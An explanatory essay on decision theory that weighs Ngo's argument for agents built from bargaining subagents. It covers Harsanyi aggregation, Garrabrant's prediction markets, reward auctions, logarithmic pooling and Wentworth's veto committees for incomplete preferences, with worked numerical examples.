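Ngo's positive argument for subagents starts from the fact that an agent that can't run every program must often act on plans it hasn't fully checked. Agents learn many of their rules of thumb by trial and error, often without knowing why the rules work, while a planner reasons in other concepts. Those concepts may leave out something that a rule of thumb accounts for, so Ngo wants a conflict with the rule to count against the plan even when nobody can explain the conflict in the plan's concepts.

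Suppose Carla wants to move her restaurant's kitchen upstairs. Based on a budget of rents and wages, she calculates a 90% chance that the move will pay off. After twenty years of cooking, she has a strong feeling that it will fail, but she can't say which figure in the budget is wrong. If she counts the feeling only after she turns it into a correction to the budget, she will end up ignoring it. Ngo concludes that any agent that isn't a near-perfect planner needs a way to make decisions that takes account of the verdicts of parts with different ontologies.

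This is a good argument for keeping several models, but it doesn't yet show that an agent needs parts with interests. Carla could keep a record of her feelings. If a feeling like this one came before 60% of her past failures and 10% of her past successes, she could use Bayes' rule to lower her estimate that the move will succeed from 90% to 60% (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for success, against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for failure). She would then have given weight to the objection without understanding it. Wyeth seems to mean something like this when he writes that an agent can keep incompatible models without having them fight. He strongly suspects that good algorithms for this exist, though he didn't name one to Ngo. The mixtures of part-time experts that he studied with Chiang are a candidate, at least in theory.

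Ngo can get from several models to bargaining only if the parts gain something by distorting what they report. He argues that the biggest obstacle to achieving one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts. If the part of Carla that dislikes change learns that raising the alarm gets results, it will do so more often, and her record of past feelings will become a poor guide.

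Whether this happens depends on what the learning process rewards. A commenter on Ngo's proposal pointed out that the subsystems of one animal survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them. Developers likewise tend to train an AI model as a single unit, whereas the members of a community succeed or fail partly on their own. This difference is a serious difficulty for Ngo, who hopes for a "scale-free" theory in which the same principles hold for parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

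### Why Ngo rejects a simple merger

If the parts do want different things, economists have a standard method for combining their preferences, based on a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

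Ngo's objection to merging agents by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities uses two agents, Alice and Bob, whose utilities are proportional to the number of cakes they each get. With ten cakes and weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice everything scores 6, an even split scores 5 and giving Bob everything scores 4. The agent with the larger weight therefore gets all the cakes, however small the difference. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cakes and would give all of Alice's to Bob for a bribe of one penny. Alice and Bob might like the merged agent to value fairness, but no weighted sum of their utilities includes it.

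One commenter replied that this doesn't take the linear preferences seriously, because agents with such preferences would be willing to gamble. Suppose a budget will buy 12 cakes for one agent but only 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If they split the budget evenly, each gets 6 or 4 cakes, which averages 5. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper, each gets 12 cakes half the time, which averages 6, so both should prefer the gamble. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, maximizing the weighted sum does divide the cakes between them. For example, when utility is the square root of the number of cakes and the weights are equal, splitting ten cakes evenly scores √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while giving them all to one agent scores √10 ≈ 3.2.

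Ngo accepted these points, but he thinks the arrangement fails once conditions are even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to lie about what their cakes cost, and whoever learned they would get no more cake would have a reason to break the deal. In general, agents can only find out each other's utilities by asking. Suppose Alice would gain 3 from a trip to the sea and Bob would gain 5 from a trip to the hills. An agent that adds up their reports will choose the hills if both are honest, but Alice can make it choose the sea by claiming a gain of 30.

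He therefore wants the parts to adopt an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each of them does best by following. His favorite example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, she is sure of half by her own measure, and Bob can always choose a piece worth at least half by his. But if Alice knows that Bob cares only about icing, she can do better by putting slightly more than half of the icing on a small piece and keeping the large one. Parts of the same mind may know each other well enough to try this.

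Ngo also expects the parts to bargain over procedures rather than outcomes, since they can't foresee every decision they will face. For instance, they might each take charge of one type of decision, vote, or let one part choose which other part to delegate to.

Tossing a coin for the cakes would treat Alice and Bob equally, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its results. This follows from the independence axiom, under which anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same chances. Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom. In Ngo's account, Garrabrant thinks that rational agents should be able to lock in values like fairness based on a past agreement, or even a hypothetical one. One worry is that an agent that prefers tossing the coin to giving Alice the cakes will want to toss again whenever Alice wins.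 An agent that honors the agreement stops after one toss. The drawback is that its choice then depends on what might have happened, as well as on what can still happen.

Garrabrant's alternative, which he calls geometric rationality, uses the Nash product, which multiplies the members' gains where Harsanyi's formula adds them. Giving all ten cakes to one agent scores 10 × 0 = 0, a split of seven and three scores 21, and an even split scores 25. The even split scores highest, whereas Harsanyi's equally weighted sum is the same for all three. A fair coin toss for all ten cakes also scores 25, because the Nash product averages each agent's gains over the gamble before multiplying them. An expected utility maximizer with the product as its utility would multiply first and score the toss at 0.

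Another commenter defended mergers on grounds of efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Suppose Alice and Bob can have utilities of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 7 and 7. The 7 and 7 compromise is efficient and has the highest equally weighted sum, 14. More generally, if the parties can choose between options at random, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The commenter concluded that two AI systems that merged efficiently would become an expected utility maximizer, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which utility function to maximize.

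This weakens Ngo's answer to Wyeth, which was that subagents would waste much value by tossing a coin for a leader. Suppose, as before, that a compromise is worth 0.8 to each of two subagents. Its total value is 1.6, compared with 1 for either subagent's favorite option, so a unitary agent that gave the two goals equal weight would also choose the compromise. The waste is a good reason not to pick a leader at random, but not a reason for the subagents to remain separate.

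Ngo keeps them separate because of a lack of trust. In a marriage, for example, it might be efficient for one spouse to make every decision while taking full account of the other's wishes. The other spouse would object, because nothing would make the first keep a promise to consider those wishes. So each keeps control of some decisions, even though those decisions will sometimes clash. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for similar reasons. He wants to know which mergers the parties could actually bring about.

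A commenter suggested that AI systems could solve the trust problem with an idea from Tim Freeman. Two systems would agree on a program, jointly watch the construction of a successor that runs it, then give the successor their resources and shut down. Ngo answered that this works only when the systems have explicit utility functions to merge, not when they are neural networks that nobody can interpret. He added that a system could still cheat by changing itself beforehand. For example, if it falsely claimed that it would be furious without cake, it could rewrite itself to make the claim true. He conceded that parties with simple, legible goals find it easier to merge, as companies do.

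All of this concerns separate agents that have secrets to keep from each other when they meet. The parts of one agent have a shared history and can't easily leave, so it is less clear that they need protection from each other. The comparison with marriage assumes that they do, and this assumption is largely what Wyeth disputes.

### Prediction markets for beliefs

Ngo's design starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes the brain as a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the one below. The theory treats a goal as a prediction so rigid that when the evidence goes against it, the agent acts to make it come true. Ngo defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller the subagents, which can range from one concerned with a single object to a whole ideology.

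When subagents disagree, their predictions are usually averaged, with more weight given to the confident ones, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose one subagent expects the drive to the airport to take 40 minutes, another expects 60, and the agent allows the average, 50. If the second subagent cares about catching the flight, it can report 80 to get the 60 minutes it wants.

Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market, where subagents trade shares that pay out if a prediction comes true. A subagent that pushes a price away from its honest estimate should expect to lose money. Subagents can also specialize in what they know and profit by spotting inconsistent prices.

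His formal model for this is Garrabrant induction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for reasoners that haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi should be about 10% confident that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. Every mathematical truth follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so if the digit is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of the sum.

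In the model, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A separate program keeps proving theorems. A trader is a program that takes the day's prices and outputs orders to buy and sell. The market counts as a Garrabrant inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. ("Efficient" means that the trader's running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.)

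To set prices, the algorithm works through a list of all such traders, bringing in more of them as the days go by. It limits what each can lose, adds up their orders as if they came from a single large trader, and looks for prices at which that large trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change smoothly with price. Suppose one trader orders 10 × (0.9 − *p*) shares in a statement at price *p*, and another orders 30 × (0.6 − *p*), where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.675, the first buys 2.25 shares and the second sells 2.25, so the orders cancel and the reasoner's probability for the statement is 67.5%. Traders that do well have more money to bet and so more influence over later prices.

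*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sets out what follows from the ban on unlimited profits. The price of every statement must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, making 20 cents a share each time. The settled prices obey the laws of probability, and they reach 0 only for statements that can be disproved and 1 only for statements that can be proved. In the limit, the market also gives any sequence of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it, so the market's total surprise exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant number of bits.

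Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. They acknowledge that it doesn't use its resources efficiently or make decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

Some markets do the same calculation as Bayes' rule, so a market isn't necessarily evidence for coalitions. Suppose two traders have $50 each. One thinks rain is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 40% likely, and each divides its money between rain and no rain in those proportions. A contract that pays $1 if it rains then costs 60 cents. If it rains, the first trader ends up with $50 × 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ $67 and the second with $33. After seeing rain, a Bayesian who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts would also be 67% confident in the first and 33% in the second.

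Traders in a Garrabrant market can bet on what they understand and stay out of everything else. This would help in the case of Joe and Carl, the friends who each understand only half of the magician's coin flips. But these traders are fixed programs with bank balances, and the market's prices form a single set of beliefs that a unitary agent could use as its own.

Ngo also appeals to a result by Andrew Critch, who studied how expected utility maximizers with different beliefs should share control of a joint decision-maker. Critch found that they should bet their influence on their disagreements, so that those who predict well gain power. Unlike in the rain market, a bad forecaster's goals lose influence along with its forecasts. Ngo reads this as evidence that bargaining tends to produce something like a prediction market. But the result assumes parties with different goals, so it can't show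 that a mind needs to contain such parties.

### Auctions for actions

Ngo doesn't think prediction markets can choose actions. A subagent that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any one piece of it, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen has to coordinate every piece. If one part of a cyclist wants to pass a tree on the left and another wants to pass it on the right, averaging the two plans steers the bike into the tree. One plan has to be chosen, so each subagent has a reason to exaggerate the merits of its own.

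Bidding can remove that reason. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions, each followed by a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of programs, called hypotheses. For each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. It bids the amount it promises, or everything it owns if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets.

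Suppose hypothesis A always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.3, while hypothesis B always promises and delivers 0.5. A starts with 2 units of money and B with 1. A wins the first two rounds, paying 0.9 and getting back 0.3 each time, which leaves it with 0.8. It bids all of that in the third round and ends up with 0.3. In the fourth round A can bid only 0.3, so B wins with a bid of 0.5. From then on B pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back each round.

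The boastful hypothesis might still be right about some later decision, so the agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round. Over time, each hypothesis receives an infinite total, which gives it endless chances to recover, but the amount paid out per round across all hypotheses shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one schedule in which the hypothesis in place *i* on the list receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. The tenth hypothesis receives only about 0.14 in total over the first million rounds. If it promises 0.9 and rivals keep bidding 0.5, it will take an extremely long time to win its first auction.

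An agent of this kind meets two conditions. First, averaged over time, the rewards it expects don't exceed the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it and can keep rejecting it only if the rewards from those tests fall further and further short of the predictions. Together, these conditions mean that if an efficient program can always identify an option that guarantees a reward of at least 0.6, the agent will come to average at least 0.6. For example, it learns to take a sure 0.6 over a bet on remote digits of pi that it can't predict.

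The approach also handles a problem that the standard theory can't. An agent can take a sure ½, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the ½ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always want the other option. The bidding agent learns to take the ½, because doing so always yields the reward predicted by the hypothesis that recommends it. This is some help to agents like Emmy, whose world contains other agents that can predict her.

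The auction penalizes overclaiming more reliably than underclaiming. A hypothesis that can deliver 0.9 while its best rival bids 0.5 would gain most by bidding 0.51. Competition from other hypotheses with the same recommendation may push the bid up, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, would also work. Ngo says that rational subagents will never bid more than they expect to receive. A commenter replied that a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. The theory doesn't cover such long-term scheming, because its hypotheses are fixed programs and the agent only has to maximize the reward from the present decision.

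For the dispute with Wyeth, it matters more that every bidder in this auction earns the same kind of reward, which comes from outside. The hypotheses have separate accounts, but the same standard of success applies to all of them. So the auction shows how separately rewarded parts can serve a single objective, which is close to what Wyeth thinks coalitions do.

The auction is also a poor model of the objection that Ngo most wants to protect. Carla's feeling about the kitchen can bid for staying put, but it can't lower her budget's bid, so the budget will win if it has a good record and promises 0.9. A prediction market does better, since the part of her that knows kitchens could sell shares in "the move will pay off". The parts would need to share that statement but not the reasons behind it, which is an advantage over merging their ontologies. However, Carla's own record of her feelings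 has the same advantage and needs no market.

Garrabrant's traders and the auction's hypotheses both come from lists fixed in advance, so neither system creates concepts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the auction's list to the set of possibilities that a Bayesian considers from the start. Any concept that an efficient program could use is already somewhere on such a list. New traders join over time as the algorithm works down its list.

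Ngo could say that his subagents learn, unlike these traders. A subagent that stood to profit from a new concept would have a reason to look for one. But then the market would only reward the discovery, and the concept would come from learning inside the subagent, which neither formal model describes.

### Votes for values

Markets and auctions need something to settle the bets, such as an event or a reward. When subagents disagree about which goals to pursue, no event will show who was right, so Ngo would have them vote. He borrows a method from Newberry and Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament whose members represent different moral views. Each member votes for an option, and the parliament chooses as if by drawing one ballot at random, so each option's probability of being chosen equals its share of the vote.

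A member's ballot matters only if the parliament draws it, so without side deals each member does best to vote for its real favorite. Because the draw is random, the method is also not covered by Arrow's theorem, under which no non-random way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

Members can still gain by making deals. Suppose two subagents each have 30% of the vote. Each values its own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8, and neither values what the remaining 40% will vote for. If they vote separately, each expects 0.3. If both switch to the compromise, it wins 60% of the time and each expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These pairs can then make deals with other pairs, and Ngo expects this to produce a hierarchy of coalitions. The method's weakness, he acknowledges, is that members have an incentive to start from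 extreme positions so that others will offer them more to compromise.

The vote gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent can judge a plan by how close its likely results come to that distribution. Ngo can then describe the whole coalition as having beliefs (its market prices) and goals (the output of its vote). His central conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that expected utility maximizers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this system.

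Mechanisms that are safe alone may not be safe together. In the full design, the vote would presumably decide which results count as success, and the auction would pay subagents for achieving them. A subagent that is good at making money would then have a reason to vote for making money to count as success, even if it cared more about something else. Ngo may have a way to prevent this, but his sketch doesn't include one.

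### When pooling benefits every part

Ngo has since helped prove theorems about when agents gain from acting as one. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each agent as a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution stands for both what the agent expects and what it prefers. The agent acts by drawing an outcome from its distribution, and its utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome.

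Lee and colleagues combine agents by logarithmic pooling. They raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale the products so they add up to 1 across outcomes. For two agents of equal weight, the pooled probability before rescaling is the square root of the product of their probabilities. An agent benefits if its average utility is higher when outcomes come from the pooled distribution than when they come from its own.

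With only two possible outcomes, if two subagents have different distributions, one can't benefit without the other losing. Suppose one subagent gives staying in a probability of 0.6 and going out 0.4, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The equal pool gives staying in about 0.79. Both subagents prefer staying in. The first gains 0.08 in average utility because the pool gives that outcome a higher probability than its own distribution does. The second loses 0.25 because the pool gives it a lower one.

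Lee and colleagues prove that every subagent can gain when there are three or more outcomes, and they give a method for constructing examples. In one example, two subagents both strongly favor staying home, but one mildly likes the cinema and the other mildly likes the pub.

| | Home | Cinema | Pub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Second subagent | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
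| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The pool gives the cinema a probability of √(0.100 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 0.011 after rescaling. The first subagent's average utility rises from −0.333 under its own distribution to −0.204 under the pool, a gain of about 0.13, and the second gains the same amount. Each gives up most of its chance of its favorite outing but avoids nearly all of the other's chance of theirs, and they stay home more often.

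The gain depends on what Lee and colleagues compare the pool with. Acting alone, the first subagent draws its outcomes at random and goes to the cinema a tenth of the time, even though it gives staying home a much higher utility. If it stayed home every night, its average utility would be ln 0.899 ≈ −0.106, which is better than the pool offers. So the example shows that two agents that act somewhat at random can gain from a pool that makes them more consistent, but not that an expected utility maximizer would gain by joining.

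Pooling can also hurt agents whose goals conflict. Suppose two subagents each give probability 0.9 to a different favorite outcome and 0.05 to each of the other two. Both lose about 1.3 under an equally weighted pool. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of weights benefits everyone.

They also consider linear pooling, which takes the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. This is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen agent decide. They prove that linear pooling can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. In the example with the cinema and the pub, each subagent would lose about 0.23. This supports Ngo's view that subagents shouldn't choose a leader by lot, at least under this measure of welfare.

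The theorems offer less support for his hope of agents made of agents at every level. An agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the level below. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can also be written as a pool of two or any larger number of different subagents, so being able to describe an agent this way isn't evidence that it contains them. Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the personas of language models, but they say its components need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained model.

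Logarithmic pooling gives each agent something like the veto that Ngo wants. If any agent with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled distribution does too, and the agent doesn't have to explain why. But all the agents must describe the world with the same list of outcomes. The model therefore excludes the differences in ontology that motivate Ngo's argument, and it has no way to add an outcome that nobody had thought of.

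### Choosing to listen

One commenter questioned whether an agent needs any of this structure built in. A single agent could choose to be guided by other computations, by committing to how it will use their outputs before knowing what they are. It could consult a prediction market this way, or ask what a coalition would endorse and then do it. The computation needn't be an agent. On this view, Carla could simply decide in advance to take a certain kind of unease seriously, without containing a cautious cook with interests of its own.

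Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the idea of a company because individuals could make separate contracts with each other. In principle they could, but it is much easier to describe one policy that covers all of a company's staff than a separate agreement between every pair of employees. Some events, such as a political struggle over that policy, are also hard to understand by looking at one person at a time. Ngo expects realistic agents to form clusters whose members listen to each other, and he thinks that calling anything a single agent already means deciding which cluster to count.

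The commenter agreed that companies are worth studying but wouldn't define individuals as companies or say that only companies have agency. Ngo's comparison is a good defense of the weakest reading of his claim, that coalitions are a useful way to describe some agents. It doesn't support the stronger reading, that an agent with limited computation must be a coalition to invent concepts, because a person who runs a business alone can also have new ideas.

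## What incomplete preferences show about internal committees

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that does neither for some pair of options has incomplete preferences. In 2019, John Wentworth argued that such agents behave like committees of subagents, which seemed to give the idea of subagents some mathematical support. In 2023, he withdrew a central part of the argument because he had concluded that the subagents would have good reason to merge.

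### Gaps and ties

Suppose Dana can't choose between a job as an accountant and a job as a musician. If she is indifferent, any small improvement to one job should settle the choice, such as an extra dollar a year for accounting. If the extra dollar doesn't settle it, her preferences have a gap. She prefers accounting with the dollar to accounting without it, but has no preference between either of them and music. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps like this are everywhere in ordinary life, and that decision theory should have advice for people who have them.

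No single utility function can represent Dana's preferences. It would have to give music the same number as accounting both with and without the dollar, but those two accounting options must have different numbers.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, suggests thinking of someone like Dana as having an imprecise exchange rate between the things she values. Say accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. At one end of Dana's range, love has a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, so accounting wins by 6 to 4. At the other end the weights are reversed, and music wins by 6 to 4. A raise that lifts accounting's money score to 11 changes its totals to 6.6 and 4.4, so each job still wins at one end. Dana has a definite preference only when the same job wins at both ends.

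### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's example was an agent that chooses pizzas. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with one. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has. If we draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the agent would swap it for, no arrow joins pepperoni and mushroom. The graph has no loops, so nobody can lead the agent round in a circle and charge it a penny for each swap.

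A committee of two would make the same choices if both members had to agree to every swap. One member scores a pizza 1 if it has pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for mushroom. Plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap if at least one member gains and neither loses. Switching from pepperoni to mushroom would lower the first member's score by a point, so that member vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the reverse.

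Wentworth pointed out that if a graph of preferences over a finite set of options has no loops, some committee of this kind can represent it. The smallest number of members needed is called the graph's order dimension. A complete ranking needs one member and the pizza graph needs two. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, and an agent whose only preference is for adding toppings needs ten members. Other preferences over 1,024 options need far more, up to 512. One commenter objected that the number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it, so unless real preferences are fairly simple, the committee could have more members than the world has atoms. Another replied that real preferences probably are simple, because people care about a limited number of things, not arbitrary combinations of atoms.

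This argument depends mostly on the rule of unanimity, as Wentworth agreed when a reader pointed it out. Under majority rule, three members who rank options A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. The committee would therefore accept a series of trades that returned it to where it started. A veto committee also differs from Wyeth's Nash-bargaining coalition, which strictly preferred a coin toss to either the theatre or a night at home. If a veto committee already had theatre tickets, the theatre-lover would block the toss, because it lowers that member's expected score from 1 to ½. Evidence that an agent behaves like a veto committee is therefore not evidence that it bargains in the way Wyeth had in mind.

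Wentworth was mainly interested in agents whose preferences depend on their history. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent until we treat "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly between those two states, so there is a gap between them.

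Financial markets have gaps in their preferences for a similar reason. Suppose a market consists of two traders with $100 between them, one of whom buys only tea and the other only coffee. If the tea drinker has $70, the market buys $70 worth of tea. If an earlier bet had left the tea drinker with $30, the market would buy $30 worth at the same prices. The richer trader will never give away $40, so the market won't move from either distribution of wealth to the other. Wentworth concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit without maximizing any utility function, and he guessed that human behavior works in much the same way, with internal subagents as the traders.

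A reader objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind mean something more substantial than gaps in preferences. Wentworth answered with a conjecture about evolution. If an animal's mind consists of utility maximizers with vetoes, a mutation will usually produce another such mind, which still won't waste resources by cycling through the same states. A mutation to most other designs would make them start wasting resources. This is a reason to expect evolution to favor minds built around utility functions, but not much of a reason to expect several in one mind, because a mind with one utility function has the same advantage.

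### What the members might be

Economists had studied preferences with gaps long before this. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) represented such preferences with a single utility function. If the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option must have the higher number, but a higher number needn't mean that the agent has a preference. (Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as first stated and gave conditions under which it holds.) For the first pizza agent, we could assign 0 to plain, 1 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 3 to both toppings, or swap the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Either version hides the gap by making it look as if the agent prefers one topping to the other.

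Truman Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness and added what he called inertia: an agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. The pizza committee follows the same rule, but each of Bewley's agents has a single utility function and a set of probabilities. Suppose Dana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet that wins her $10 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't has an expected value between −$2 and $2, and so does the opposite bet. She turns down both. Her only goal here is money, so her preferences are incomplete only because her beliefs are unsettled.

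Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a general version for gambles with known odds. The set of prizes must be compact, as any finite set is. The agent's preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, which Wyeth's bargaining coalition breaks, and a continuity condition, under which preferences don't jump when the odds change slightly. There is then a set of utility functions such that the agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory in the 1940s, had suggested that something like this was possible but never worked it out.

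The theorem does not determine how many members the committee has. Suppose a third member joins the pizza committee and scores every topping at ½. This score is the average of the other two members' scores, so the third member never objects to a swap that both of them accept, and the committee behaves exactly as before. A 2002 draft of the paper proves that the agent's preferences determine only the largest set of utility functions that fits them. If that set contains two members who disagree, it also contains every weighted average of the two, so it has infinitely many members.

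The same draft mentions, as one reason to study incomplete preferences, that some decision makers, such as coalitions, really are several people. But the mathematics is the same whether or not the committee members are people. The two ends of Dana's exchange rate count as two members, but they aren't agents that could gain by misreporting information. She might have a gap because parts of her want different things, because she is unsure of the facts, or because she hasn't thought about it enough.

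Observing her choices may not settle which of these it is. Even the simpler question of whether someone's choices fit any incomplete preferences is hard to answer. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Mauricio Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro (2025) show that dropping the assumption of completeness makes this test computationally hard when researchers can't pick the sets of options that people choose from. Finding evidence of a real committee will probably require looking inside the agent. Wentworth likewise writes that the real test will be whether researchers find subagents in things like trained neural networks and bacteria.

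### Contracts that close the gaps

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, changed Wentworth's mind with an argument in a conversation that Soares wrote up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth took Soares's point to be that traders can sign contracts as well as swap goods, and that these contracts will turn the market into a utility maximizer. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) works through the idea with a new pizza example, in which John and David, who have to share a pizza, rate five kinds.

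| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility for John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for another kind, chosen at random. Either of them can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy therefore has a gap with both mushroom and pepperoni, just as music had a gap with both versions of Dana's accounting job. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete.

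The pizza agent that Wentworth originally used to introduce the committee doesn't have this pattern. It lacks a preference only between pepperoni and mushroom, and it ranks both above plain cheese and below a pizza with both toppings. Utilities of 0 for plain, 1 for either single topping and 2 for both describe it completely without a committee, provided that it doesn't swap when two pizzas tie.

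The vetoes make both John and David worse off than they could be. Suppose that with the vetoes, they get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. David's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0, and John's is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If each concession changes 10 pizzas in every 100, they now get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. David's expected utility rises to 2.1 and John's to 1.9.

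The contract may need randomness for both to gain from signing it. Suppose David's concession would affect 20 pizzas in every 100 while John's still affects 10. The result would be 30% mushroom, 30% anchovy and 40% pepperoni, which is worth 2.1 to John but 2.0 to David, so David gains nothing. They can fix this by tossing a coin when they sign and applying David's concession only if it lands heads. His concession then affects 10 pizzas in 100 on average, and both expect to gain as before.

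This trick works for any strongly incomplete preferences. Take two options, one better than the other, and a third that has a gap with both. Swapping the worse option for the third makes the third more common, and swapping the third for the better option makes it less common. Some pair of probabilities for accepting these swaps makes the two effects cancel, so the only overall change is from the worse option to the better one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that once no strongly incomplete preferences remain, a single utility function describes the agent. They conclude that only preferences a single utility function can describe are stable, as long as bargaining doesn't break down.

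If both concessions apply, John and David will jointly rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Adding up their utilities gives the same order, with totals of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 0, so they have become the kind of merged agent that Harsanyi's theorem describes. Wyeth predicted that coalitions would collapse into expected utility maximizers, and this example supports his prediction better than his own argument does. The contract avoids the waste of choosing a leader by coin toss, since both members expect to do better than before.

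The contract must be binding. If the coin lands tails, David keeps his veto, and the result is 30% mushroom, 50% anchovy and 20% pepperoni. That is worth 2.2 to David but only 1.7 to John, who was getting 1.8 without any contract and will now want his veto back. Ngo's worry about trust therefore applies here too, though less so if something outside the members makes the change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network could complete an agent's preferences in advance.

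That suggestion also helps with an oddity in the setup. John and David ignore the future whenever they consider a swap, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. If they always planned ahead, they might accept a worse pizza so they could trade it later, such as a mushroom pizza if vegetarians were offering sausage for it. A pizza's value to them would then depend on how much time they had left and what they had learned about the vegetarians, so the contract would have to be a policy for many situations rather than a fixed ranking.

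John and David must also agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks that John's concession will affect only 2 pizzas in 100, while his own will affect 10. He then expects 38% mushroom, 32% anchovy and 30% pepperoni, which is worth 1.94 to him, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people who disagree about the future can also make bets or buy insurance, and that some such contract may rescue the argument, but they don't construct one. The assumption that the parties agree matters a great deal for the dispute between Ngo and Wyeth, because Ngo's main reason for wanting subagents is that parts with different concepts make different predictions. If Carla's unease about moving her kitchen reflects something her budget leaves out, a contract that stops the unease from blocking the move also removes that information from the decision.

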